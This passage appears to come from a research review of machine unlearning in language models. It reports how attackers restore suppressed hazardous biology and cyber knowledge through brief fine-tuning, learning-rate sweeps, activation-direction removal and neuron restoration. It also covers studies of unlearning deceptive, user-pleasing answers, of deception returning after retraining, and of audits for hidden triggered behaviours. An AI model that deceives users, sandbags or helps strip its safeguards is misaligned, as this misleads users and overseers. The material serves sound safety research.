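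A relearning test could also miss knowledge the model still has. For example, the model might block each birthday separately, so that unblocking some would not unblock the others. To see how likely this was, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still contained the facts. They taught it birth dates by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. The retain set was other people's birth dates, which pushed the model to block particular people rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and stayed at 82% on the retain set. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forget set to 83%.

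That is reassuring about the test, although Deeb and Roger accept that it could still fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. A bigger problem for capability unlearning is that the test only works on separate facts. A developer can't divide the ability to write code into unrelated parts, because practice on some problems makes a model better at the rest. The same is presumably true of finding flaws in software, so the test is a better measure of a model's knowledge of virology than of its skill at hacking.

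### Recovery from ten examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, restored the capability with much less data. They fine-tuned the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten samples from the retain set, which contains general biology and by design leaves out the hazardous material. Unlearning had lowered the model's WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 61.6%. That is about 400 more correct answers, none of which were in the ten samples. The model's MMLU score hardly changed.

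Łucki and colleagues call these samples "unrelated", which is slightly too strong for general biology. But ten texts could not teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions, so most of that knowledge must have survived RMU.

They did the same to a model unlearned with NPO, whose score rose from 29.5% to 52.7%, and to one trained to refuse questions on the subject, whose score rose from 27.9% to 57.0%. The RMU model regained about 92% of its lost points, the refusal-trained model 80% and the NPO model 66%. On this evidence, RMU, the most prominent method for unlearning dangerous knowledge, was easier to undo than ordinary refusal training. The NPO model recovered least, although NPO had also lowered its MMLU score by six points. With 1,000 retain samples, all three models recovered completely.

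Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's score without training it. They found the pattern that unlearning had added to each layer's activations and cancelled it while the model was running, which brought the score to 64.7%. No weights changed, so the model can't have learned anything new. The same technique raised NPO's score only to 45.1%, so NPO's effect seems to be less concentrated in one pattern.

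### Learning rates and the position in 2026

These 2024 studies examined the methods of the time on models with seven or eight billion weights. Most of those methods were not designed to survive retraining, though researchers have since proposed many methods intended to survive it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) tested ten earlier defences on Llama-3.1-8B, and none withstood ordinary fine-tuning once the attacker varied the learning rate.

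The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. If it is too small, the model barely changes, and if it is too large, training wrecks the model. An attacker will try several values, so a defence that works at only one offers little protection. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each model on WMDP biology data at five learning rates and counted the steps each took to score above 60%. The table gives some of their results, averaged over three runs.

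| Model | Score before retraining | Lowest rate (0.000001) | Five times higher | Thirty times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 93 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 steps | 33 steps | 20 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 40 steps | 23 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | 66 steps | 46 steps |
| NPO+SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% after 510 steps | 73 steps | 63 steps |
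| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 126 steps | 66 steps |

After tamper-resistant training, 510 steps of further training at the lowest learning rate raised the score by less than two points. At five times that rate, the model passed 60% after 126 steps, so testing only the lowest rate would have made the defence seem robust.

Unlike Deeb and Roger, Rosati and colleagues trained the models directly on the dangerous subject, so some of the recovery may be new learning. Their test measures how much training an attacker needs to make the model useful again. Even the model with no unlearning needed 10 steps at the highest rate, and the methods in the table added between 10 and 56 more. Those extra steps are a very small obstacle for someone who was going to fine-tune the model anyway. The test covered one model and one subject, but the failures were consistent across methods that work in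 quite different ways. Data filtering, the tenth defence, lasted longest.

### Making the model hard to train

Rosati and colleagues also offer a defence, SpecDef, which is meant to make further training fail at any learning rate. It multiplies the strongest effects of a few layers by a large number, such as 10,000, and inserts extra layers that cancel the change, so the model gives the same answers as before. But its loss now curves so sharply that an update of ordinary size overshoots and ruins the model. If the attacker takes smaller steps to avoid this, the updates are too small to have any effect.

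Some theory supports the idea that increasing the curvature of the loss slows retraining. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, the best general method that uses only gradients needs a number of steps that grows with the square root of the curvature. If a developer increases the curvature by a factor of 10,000, the attacker needs about 100 times as many steps.

In tests on a Llama model already unlearned with ELM, a multiplier of 10,000 made training break down at all five learning rates, usually within about ten steps. The same multiplier protected a model with 20 billion weights. Three training algorithms that adapt to the shape of the loss didn't get around the defence when the multiplier was high enough.

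However, SpecDef doesn't remove any information, and it works only if the attacker doesn't understand it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that someone who recognised the extra layers could undo the change. They also prove that, under fairly standard assumptions, an informed attacker can defeat any defence of this kind by using a somewhat larger model. Choosing a bigger multiplier doesn't prevent this, because the effort required of the attacker grows only with the multiplier's logarithm. They recommend such defences mainly against accidental misuse, and conclude that protection against determined attackers will have to come from something other than slower training.

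### A shared block, and unlearning in layers

Researchers have offered several explanations for why retraining on a few texts brings back hundreds of facts. Most assume that unlearning makes some change that affects all the forget texts at once, so retraining on a few texts reverses that change and restores all the facts it suppressed. Researchers disagree about what that change is.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that unlearning adds an *inhibitor*, a mechanism that detects a certain kind of context and suppresses what the model would otherwise output. If one inhibitor covers the whole forget set, an attacker only has to break that one inhibitor.

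They reasoned that a developer could make the model build several inhibitors by unlearning in stages. Suppose the forget set has three parts, A, B and C. In the first stage, the developer makes the model unlearn A while training it to keep B and C, so whatever blocks A must not block B or C. In the second stage, the model unlearns A and B but keeps C, and in the third it unlearns all three. An attacker who then retrains the model on B should break the inhibitors that cover B, which may also cover C. But the inhibitor from the first stage covers only A, so it should survive.

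Layered unlearning worked well in a toy problem, where a small program had to forget two groups of points on a plane, A and B. Retraining on B brought accuracy on A back to 93% after ordinary unlearning and to 30% after layered unlearning. Qian and colleagues then applied both ordinary and layered versions of RMU to Zephyr-7B. The table gives the percentage of WMDP questions that the model answered correctly after retraining on another part of the forget set, which was formatted as either multiple-choice questions or plain text.

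| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, plain text | Layered RMU, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |

An attacker who had only C and trained on questions recovered almost nothing about A. This is good evidence for inhibitors, because the pattern follows from how the stages work and would be hard to explain otherwise. It is less impressive as a defence, because the barrier works in only one direction, and an attacker who starts with material from A does slightly better against layered RMU than against ordinary RMU. A developer could put the most dangerous facts in A but can't control which facts an attacker already has.

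Plain text was also a stronger attack than questions. When the attacker retrained on B, using plain text instead of questions cut the advantage of layering from 10 points to 4. Layering helped more consistently with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. It reduced recovery from retraining on questions by 3 to 14 points for every combination of parts, although scores stayed at 40% or higher. More layers might help further, but the model has to distinguish every part from every other, and the number of pairs rises from 3 with three parts to 45 with ten.

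### Dominant directions in the activations

Xiao, Xu and colleagues look for the shared change in the model's activations in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). Across many texts, a layer's activations vary a lot in a few directions, called *dominant components*, and only slightly in the rest, called *minor components*. The dominant components mostly reflect what the texts have in common, while the minor components hold more of what is particular to each text.

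When they unlearned material from Llama-3.1-8B, most of the change was in the dominant components. Retraining then reversed it, often by more than 90%, while it reversed changes in the minor components much less. They derive an approximate formula for this from a simplified model of training:

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* × σ² × *n*)

where σ² is how much the activations vary in a given direction, *n* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose that after some number of steps, *c* × σ² × *n* is 3 for a dominant direction. Retraining has then reversed 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed only 3%, and the attacker would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 95%.

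The obvious remedy is to place the unlearning where retraining can't easily undo it. Xiao and colleagues do this with *minor component unlearning* (MCU), which subtracts the dominant components from the activations before calculating the forget loss. They combined it with *collapse of irrelevant representations* (CIR), a 2025 method by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang that removes the dominant components from the gradient before each update.

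They tested both as Deeb and Roger had proposed, by retraining the model on 80% of the facts and testing it on the rest. The results below start from MLP Breaking, a method that takes the parts of the network thought to store facts and pushes their outputs away from the original values.

| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning | WMDP biology after retraining | WMDP cyber after retraining | MMLU after biology unlearning |
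|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 55.8% | 58.7% |
| With MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 52.0% | 60.3% |
| With CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 37.2% | 64.8% |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 31.6% | 64.5% |

The original model scored 64.0% on the biology questions and 65.1% on MMLU. With both methods, the biology score was near chance after retraining, and the model had lost almost no general ability. No method in Deeb and Roger's tests did nearly as well on facts from the main training run.

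Most of the gain came from CIR. MCU made little difference alone, and adding it to CIR improved the biology result by only 3.3 points, which would be within sampling error on a test of 157 questions, the size Deeb and Roger used. MCU was also sensitive to how many components it removed. With two, the biology score after retraining was 36.7%, worse than with CIR alone. But recovery was higher on both subjects when the same number of random directions was removed instead of the dominant ones. This supports the explanation, although the extra protection is modest.

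The gains also appeared on two other models of similar size. But Rosati and colleagues did not include CIR among their ten defences, and their paper came out before MCU. Facts in V are also an easier test than theirs, in which the attacker trains on the dangerous subject itself. Someone still needs to run that test on CIR at a wide range of learning rates.

### Shared sentence forms

A third account concerns the wording of the forget set. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors from a Llama-2 model, then tried to make it produce the authors' full names again. They compared retraining on questions about other details of the same authors, such as their birthplaces, with retraining on questions asking for different authors' full names in the same wording.

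Retraining on similarly worded questions about other authors restored more of the unlearned authors' names than retraining on facts about those authors did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the facts restored no names, while a few updates on the questions brought the names back. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase "the full name of the author is" more strongly than the names themselves. Once retraining restored the phrase, the model produced the names again.

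Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier benchmark, BLUR, which had found that training on texts about a related topic restores the most unlearned information. BLUR had often used more training steps for the related texts, and when Yoon and colleagues used the same number for every text, most of the advantage disappeared. In one case, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as descriptions of Harry Potter did. Since the filler contains no information about Harry Potter, this is also striking evidence that unlearning had not removed that information from the model.

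Their defence is to have another language model paraphrase the forget set before unlearning, so that the questions no longer share a form that the model can suppress instead of the names. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, retraining brought back none of the names. The model also forgot in fewer steps, which did less damage. Its average score on the retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 with the original wording.

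This improvement takes little extra work, but the test of it was fairly easy. TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning, its questions are unusually repetitive, and the attack relied on the weakness that the paraphrases were meant to remove. Sentence form also can't fully explain relearning, because Deeb and Roger unlearned ordinary sentences and retrained on multiple-choice questions, and the facts still came back.

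### Unlearning deception

Developers might also want to unlearn a behaviour, such as giving an answer that contradicts the model's own knowledge. Tang and Khanna studied this in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (September 2026), using two models that write out their reasoning, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. When told to keep the user happy, QwQ would recall where Concorde was built and then agree with the user's wrong answer. Unlearning has to remove the connection between pressure and the false answer, because removing the knowledge would not help. Sandbagging is similar, since a sandbagging model also has the right answer and gives a worse one.

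PACT compares the model's answers to each question with and without the pressure and collects the cases where they differ. It then trains the model to acknowledge the pressure in its reasoning, decline to follow it, and give its own honest answer. Deceptive answers to new questions fell from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the DeepSeek model.

Ten training steps on deceptive answers undid most of this. The share of answers that an automatic check flagged as deceptive rose from 2.9% to 59.3% in QwQ, and from 6.8% to 78.6% in the DeepSeek model. The attacker didn't need the examples used in unlearning, because ten from unseen questions worked about as well. Some of the deception may have been newly learned, since the same training made Tang and Khanna's original models deceive on 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly. But those rates are lower than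 the ones in the unlearned models, so at least part of the old behaviour had survived.

Tang and Khanna then hardened a simpler version of their method against retraining. During unlearning, the program repeatedly simulates 16 steps of an attack and adjusts the weights so that the model stays honest afterwards, a technique they took from TAR. Each unlearning step then takes about ten times as much computation. The hardened models withstood retraining on ten pairs, after which only 4.0% of QwQ's answers and 10.7% of the DeepSeek model's were flagged. With twenty-five pairs, the protection failed in QwQ. Retraining at three times the simulated learning rate also broke the protection, raising the share of flagged answers to 72.9% in QwQ and 49.5% in the DeepSeek model. Like the defences that Rosati and colleagues tested, the hardening worked against roughly the attack its designers had anticipated.

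Hardening also made the models worse at using context. The simpler method had already taught them to reason as if the pressure weren't there, and hardening strengthened that habit. The original QwQ mentioned the user in nearly all of its reasoning under pressure. That fell to 34% after unlearning and to 7% with hardening, so anyone monitoring the chain of thought would see less. The hardened QwQ also followed only 70.6% of the harmless instructions in its system prompt, down from 94.2%. PACT avoids most of these side effects, but Tang and Khanna leave combining it with hardening to future work.

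## What inspection of the network shows

Besides retraining a model, researchers can look for knowledge that has survived unlearning by inspecting the network while it answers, or by changing only small, known parts of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research scheme at the AI company Anthropic. They used public models that other researchers had already put through unlearning, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

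### Answer probabilities

In a standard multiple-choice test, the model receives four lettered options and outputs a letter. It has to work out the answer, match it to an option and produce the right letter, and unlearning could disrupt any of these steps. Researchers can skip the last two by removing the letters and measuring the probability the model assigns to the full text of each answer.

A language model predicts one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

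*p*(answer) = *p*(token 1) × *p*(token 2) × *p*(token 3) × …

where each probability takes account of the question and the tokens so far. Suppose the right answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives 0.04, and the best wrong answer, also three tokens long, gets 0.01. Now suppose unlearning halves the probability of every token. The two answers fall to 0.005 and 0.00125. The model has become much less likely to write the right answer, but it still ranks it first by the same margin as before.

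A high rank for the right answer doesn't prove that the model knows it, because that answer may sound more plausible than the others. Ideally, researchers would also check how the answer ranks in a model that never saw the facts.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. They give the model a few hundred questions, each with a proposed answer, and save the activations at one layer. Then they label each pair right or wrong and look for weights *w* and a number *b* such that

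score = *w* · *h* + *b*

is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. Here *h* is the list of activations, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If right answers tend to produce activations like (3, 1) and wrong ones (1, 3), then *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0 give scores of 2 and −2.

The important result is the probe's accuracy on unrelated facts held out of its training, as in Deeb and Roger's relearning test. If the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones on those facts while the model's own answers are no better than guessing, the activations contain information that the model isn't using.

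A probe's failure to find knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The information might be in a form that a simple classifier can't read, or in weights that the question didn't activate. Noise could also obscure it at the layer the researchers examined.

### Restoring and switching off neurons

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of *neurons*. A neuron reads the current activations, computes one number for how strongly it fires, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to a running total that later layers read. Leaving out the other parts of the layer, we can write this as

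new activations = old activations + *a*₁ × *v*₁ + *a*₂ × *v*₂ + …

where *a*₁ is how strongly the first neuron fires and *v*₁ is its fixed output vector. To switch a neuron off, researchers set its *a* to zero. To restore a neuron in an unlearned model, they return it to its state before unlearning. If right answers come back, the change to that neuron was helping to suppress them. A probe can't establish this, because it only shows what information is present and not what the model does with it.

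Many researchers had given up on studying single neurons because one neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text. Shone and Dunlap study both what makes a neuron fire and what it outputs. They use the J-lens, which Anthropic released in July 2026, to translate a neuron's output vector into the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

Inspecting neurons needs no extra training or labelled examples. When Shone and Dunlap used this method to detect harmful text, it generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

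### Results for 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity, using the 1,987 cyber questions in WMDP. On the standard test, some models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give. But when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions the original model had got right, as Infobae reports.

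"Most" is a fairly low bar, because the original models got some of their right answers by luck. Zephyr-7B, for example, scored 44% on these questions before unlearning, or about 874 right answers. The usual correction for guessing implies that about 503 of these came from knowledge and the other 371 from lucky guesses. A model that had lost all of this knowledge and guessed afresh would rank the right answer first on only 25% of the 874. But it might still rank the same plausible-sounding options first as before. If it repeated every lucky guess and chose at random on the rest, it would reach 57%. A model that ranks the right answer first on just over half of the 874 could therefore have lost a good deal of this knowledge.

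The experiments on neurons are harder to dismiss. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that one tested model had about 460,000 neurons, and that in several models, restoring only a few dozen neurons made some suppressed answers rank first again. Infobae reports that restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

Restoring a neuron brings back a little of the original model, so the researchers might be adding knowledge as well as uncovering it. This could matter for a single fact, but it is less likely to explain many answers returning at once, because a few dozen neurons are only about one in ten thousand of the model's neurons.

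The 23 models were ones that happened to be public, so the count of 14 doesn't estimate how often unlearning fails in general. The study didn't cover Anthropic's commercial models, and 460,000 neurons is typical of a model with about eight billion weights, which is small by current standards. Shone and Dunlap also didn't measure whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack, which multiple-choice questions can't show.

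### Noise triggered by the topic

The methods that do best on the standard test seem to work like a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular kind of input, in this case text about cybersecurity. Infobae reports that, after unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on such text and stay weak on other text. Their output acts as noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer but leaves the knowledge in place.

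This selectivity helps explain the good test results, because noise that appears only on cybersecurity text can lower the cybersecurity score to chance without affecting the model's answers about history or cooking.

RMU is meant to do something similar, since it moves the activations on dangerous texts towards a random target. In 2024, researchers compared Zephyr-7B's activations on dangerous prompts before and after RMU. They were similar up to the eighth layer, where they suddenly diverged and the RMU model's activation vectors became much longer. The researchers averaged the difference over many prompts to estimate the direction of the noise RMU had added, then removed that direction throughout the network.

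If *d* is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of the noise, the calculation is

cleaned activations = *h* − (*h* · *d*) × *d*

Suppose that *d* is (0.6, 0.8), that the original activations were (2, 1), and that unlearning has added ten times *d*, so that *h* is now (8, 9). Then *h* · *d* is 12, and the cleaned activations are (8 − 7.2, 9 − 9.6), or (0.8, −0.6). Cleaning the original (2, 1) gives the same result. Cleaning therefore removes all of the noise, but also whatever the original activations had in the direction of *d*. This loss is large when there are only two numbers and small when there are thousands.

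Cleaning the activations only works if RMU has left something in them besides the noise. If RMU had moved them all the way to a target of (6, 8), cleaning them would leave (0, 0), with nothing to recover at that layer.

In the experiment, much of the knowledge remained. The cleaned model wrote coherent sentences again and regained about 71% of the points it had lost on WMDP's biology questions and 45% of those on cybersecurity. Based on Li and colleagues' scores for the same model, that would raise its score from 31% to about 54% on biology and from 28% to about 35% on cybersecurity. Some of its answers were fluent but wrong. When asked about drug resistance in influenza, the original model named a mutation, while the cleaned model replied that there was no known mutation.

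The researchers took the remaining gap as a sign that RMU also unlearns at a deeper level. They suggested that RMU might have turned neurons that once helped with dangerous topics into sources of noise, so that removing the noise would not restore what those neurons used to contribute. Their preliminary checks were inconclusive. But Łucki and colleagues recovered the full biology score by removing a separate direction at each layer, so for biology, at least, the gap probably reflected the limits of removing a single direction.

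Shone and Dunlap used a similar technique on models that had undergone unlearning with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT. Both methods shift the activations on cybersecurity questions in one general direction. When they removed that direction, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%, according to ifeng.com.

Before the direction was removed, the K-FADE and CUT models ranked the right answer first on fewer than half the questions. If Shone and Dunlap used the same questions for both measurements, these models would be among the nine in the count of 14 that seemed to have lost most of their answers. But most of the answers were still in the network, since a single direction can't contain hundreds of separate facts. The ranking test can therefore miss hidden knowledge as well as overstate it.

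### Answers suppressed near the output

After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the model seems to compute the right answer in its middle layers and then suppress it shortly before the output.

凤凰网 reports that these methods strengthen a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. Those neurons fire 3 to 50 times more strongly than before, and hundreds of times more with TAR. Because they respond to all kinds of text, the damage extends to text unrelated to cybersecurity. This fits the loss of general ability that other researchers found with gradient ascent and, to a lesser extent, NPO.

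The different mechanism may also explain why Łucki and colleagues recovered less capability from NPO than from RMU when they cancelled patterns in the activations. Their technique suits a change that appears on one topic and points in one direction, and it would work less well on a general change to how the model produces its output.

In both mechanisms, the suppression is a product of the unlearning procedure. The experiments give no reason to think that the models were sandbagging.

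### Why rewording a question can fail

In 2025, researchers tried to get answers out of unlearned models by rewording the prompts. This worked on models unlearned with ELM, but not on those unlearned with RMU or TAR. The result is compatible with the evidence that RMU and TAR leave knowledge in the model, because the tests let an attacker do different things.

Someone who can only write prompts cannot change the network. A reworded question about malware is still about malware, so it still triggers RMU's noise. TAR strengthens neurons that fire on all kinds of text, so there may be no wording that avoids them. Someone with access to the inside of the network can turn off the suppression by removing a direction or restoring a neuron, without needing a special prompt.

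ELM trains the model to continue dangerous texts as a novice would. Perhaps some rewordings made the questions different enough from those texts that the model returned to its old predictions. If so, ELM's weakness would be that its suppression applies too narrowly, and the result wouldn't mean that ELM leaves more knowledge in the weights than RMU does.

Like prompting, reading answer probabilities leaves the network unchanged, but it requires numbers that an ordinary chatbot user doesn't see. It also requires less ability from the model, since noise might prevent the model from matching an answer to a letter and still leave the text of the right answer slightly more probable than the text of the wrong ones.

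Rewording sometimes recovers information that a model was supposed to have unlearned. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten specific information, while changed questions and strategic prompts suggested that it hadn't. RMU and TAR withstood rewording, but a developer can't assume that other methods will, and even those two were tested only on the prompts that the researchers thought of.

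RMU may still protect a model on the developer's own servers against many jailbreaks. Li and colleagues' explanation, that a jailbroken model would lack the dangerous knowledge, appears to be wrong.

### Auditing a model for hidden changes

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which subject the model was supposed to have forgotten. Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons help when an auditor doesn't know what to look for. They used 68 fine-tuned models, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. Some had learned false facts. Others gave hints about a secret word but would never say it, even when someone guessed it. One would bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and no prompt in the audit mentioned that year.

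The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's own models, and it examined each of the 58 altered models three times with each set of tools. 凤凰网 gives these results:

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the model | 61% |
| Outputs, directions and neuron readings | 75% |

The neuron readings probably helped because fine-tuning tends to reuse neurons that already have a role. An auditor who sees that fine-tuning has strengthened food-related neurons has a clue even if the model never mentions food.

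Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using descriptions of how each model had been trained, so errors that auditor and grader share could have affected the results. A more basic limit is that the method compares each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. If a model had picked up a habit of underperforming during its main training run, the developer might have no earlier version without the habit to compare it with.

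### Whether removal must damage other abilities

Shone and Dunlap suggest that a method that really erased dangerous knowledge might do badly on today's tests. They reason that a model stores each fact across many neurons that also serve other facts, so removing one fact would harm knowledge that the developer wants to keep. If this is right, tests that reward a low score on dangerous questions and a high score on everything else would favour methods that hide knowledge.

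There is good evidence that facts are spread across many neurons. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons to see how many it took to make a model get a fact wrong. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273, according to 凤凰网. They also give an example of a neuron shared between facts. It is in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it adds the word "John" both when the question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

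Switching that neuron off would affect both answers. But a developer doesn't have to switch it off, and could instead change what makes it fire. Suppose each question reaches the neuron as a vector of length 1, and the neuron multiplies it by its input weights to decide how strongly to fire. We want it to stop firing on the password question, where it now fires with strength 1, and to respond to the Gospel question exactly as before. If *s* is the similarity between the two vectors, the smallest change to the input weights that does this has length

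1 / √(1 − *s*²)

For unrelated questions, where *s* = 0, the change has length 1. The length rises to 1.15 when *s* is 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9, and 7.1 at 0.99. A larger change is more likely to disturb the neuron's response to other questions. Real neurons are more complicated than this, and a developer would have to preserve the response to thousands of questions instead of one. Still, sharing a neuron doesn't make two facts inseparable. Separating them is harder when their contexts are more similar, and a question about breaking into a system can be very similar to one about defending it.

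Another of Shone and Dunlap's experiments suggests that some separation is possible. When they interfered with the neurons that help a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It had lost the specific answer but apparently kept the general category of writer.

Evidence from attempts at unlearning is mixed. A study listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that often match recognisable concepts. By changing a single biology feature, the researchers could make a model fail some of WMDP's biology questions with very little effect outside biology. When they changed several features to cover more topics, the side effects were at least as large as RMU's. Setting a feature to zero didn't work, so they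 had to make it negative, which looks more like suppressing the answers than removing the knowledge.

The best evidence against the argument comes from CIR, which Sondej and Yang describe in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They designed it to preserve what many texts have in common and change only what is specific to the target facts. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, it kept the biology score close to chance after retraining and lowered the MMLU score by only 0.3 points. This is strong evidence that removal does not always seriously damage general ability.

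Damage to neighbouring subjects would barely change the MMLU average, so the average doesn't rule it out. WMDP tests separate facts, which should be easier to remove than a skill. Attackers and defenders need much the same skills, so a method like CIR might have little left to change once it had set aside what they share.

The argument seems too strong as a claim about all knowledge, but it is plausible for skills that attackers and defenders share. Shone and Dunlap's results don't settle it. As Inc. Russia points out, they concern particular models and methods and don't prove that complete removal is impossible. Shone and Dunlap suggest separating dangerous information from the rest during training. Anthropic warns that this may not avoid the problem either, because some capabilities with both good and bad uses might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them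 cleanly.

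## Experiments that keep the capability out or apart during training

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the dangerous material, and most methods leave much of it in the weights. Some researchers have instead tried to control what a model learns during training. They have left dangerous texts out of the training data, copied an unlearned model's behaviour into fresh weights, or confined dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that they could later delete. These approaches hold up much better in relearning tests than ordinary unlearning. But they add work to training, and most require the developer to decide in advance which subjects are dangerous.

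### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality, more specialised text in a final phase called annealing.

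The filter had two stages. First, a language model extracted technical terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, about 91% of the total. The rest went to a small classifier trained on labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from harmless text. For example, the word search might flag advice to cover your cough because it mentions pathogens, but the classifier should let it through. The classifier read only the flagged documents, so running it took about 0.83% as much computation as training a model.

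The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of them in the main phase and 9.36% in annealing. The "weak" filter was the same in the main phase but used the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96%. To keep the amount of science about the same, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that the word search had flagged but the classifier had approved.

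The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology. When scored by answer probabilities, they did no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where filtering lowered the score less than Circuit Breaking did. Circuit Breaking is applied after training and scrambles the model's activations on a chosen subject, much like RMU.

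### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models directly on the WMDP forget set. The models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, whereas several hundred steps are usually enough for attackers to undo defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. We should expect this if the filtered models had no hidden biology knowledge for harmless training to uncover.

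The attack's 300 million tokens were still only about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good text. Even WMDP, a fairly harmless stand-in for the material an attacker would want, was expensive to make. But nobody knows how the effort of making such a data set relates to the damage it can do.

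They also used only one learning rate for these attacks. When Rosati and colleagues tried several, the attacks succeeded even on filtered models, although those models may simply have learned the subject from scratch. Filtering removes knowledge that an attacker could build on, but it can't stop the attacker from teaching the model the subject.

The filtered models were also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and they didn't turn any of the models into assistants. We therefore can't tell from the study how much a frontier model would infer from the biology that remains after filtering.

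Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and other harmful content filtered out, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas being rude or complying with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. If so, filtering could keep a model from learning virology but probably not from learning to underperform on a test.

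### Perfect imitation with the capability still inside

A developer who has already trained a model on the dangerous texts could try distillation. The student model reads a text and predicts each next token, and training moves its predictions towards those of the teacher. If the teacher gives a token probability *p* and the student gives it *q*, the loss is

loss = sum over possible tokens of *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

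which is zero when the two models agree exactly.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this to test what happens when unlearning meets the ideal standard almost perfectly, judged by behaviour. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. Then they trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

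Both students learned to give almost the same predictions as the English-only model, on Korean text as well as English. Lee and colleagues then trained them on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had started as the bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned about as slowly as the English-only model. They found this at every learning rate they tried, and found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the students were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

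The formerly bilingual model would have seemed almost perfectly unlearned if judged only by its behaviour. So a standard that compares only the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models can't show whether a capability was removed or just suppressed, even if the outputs match closely.

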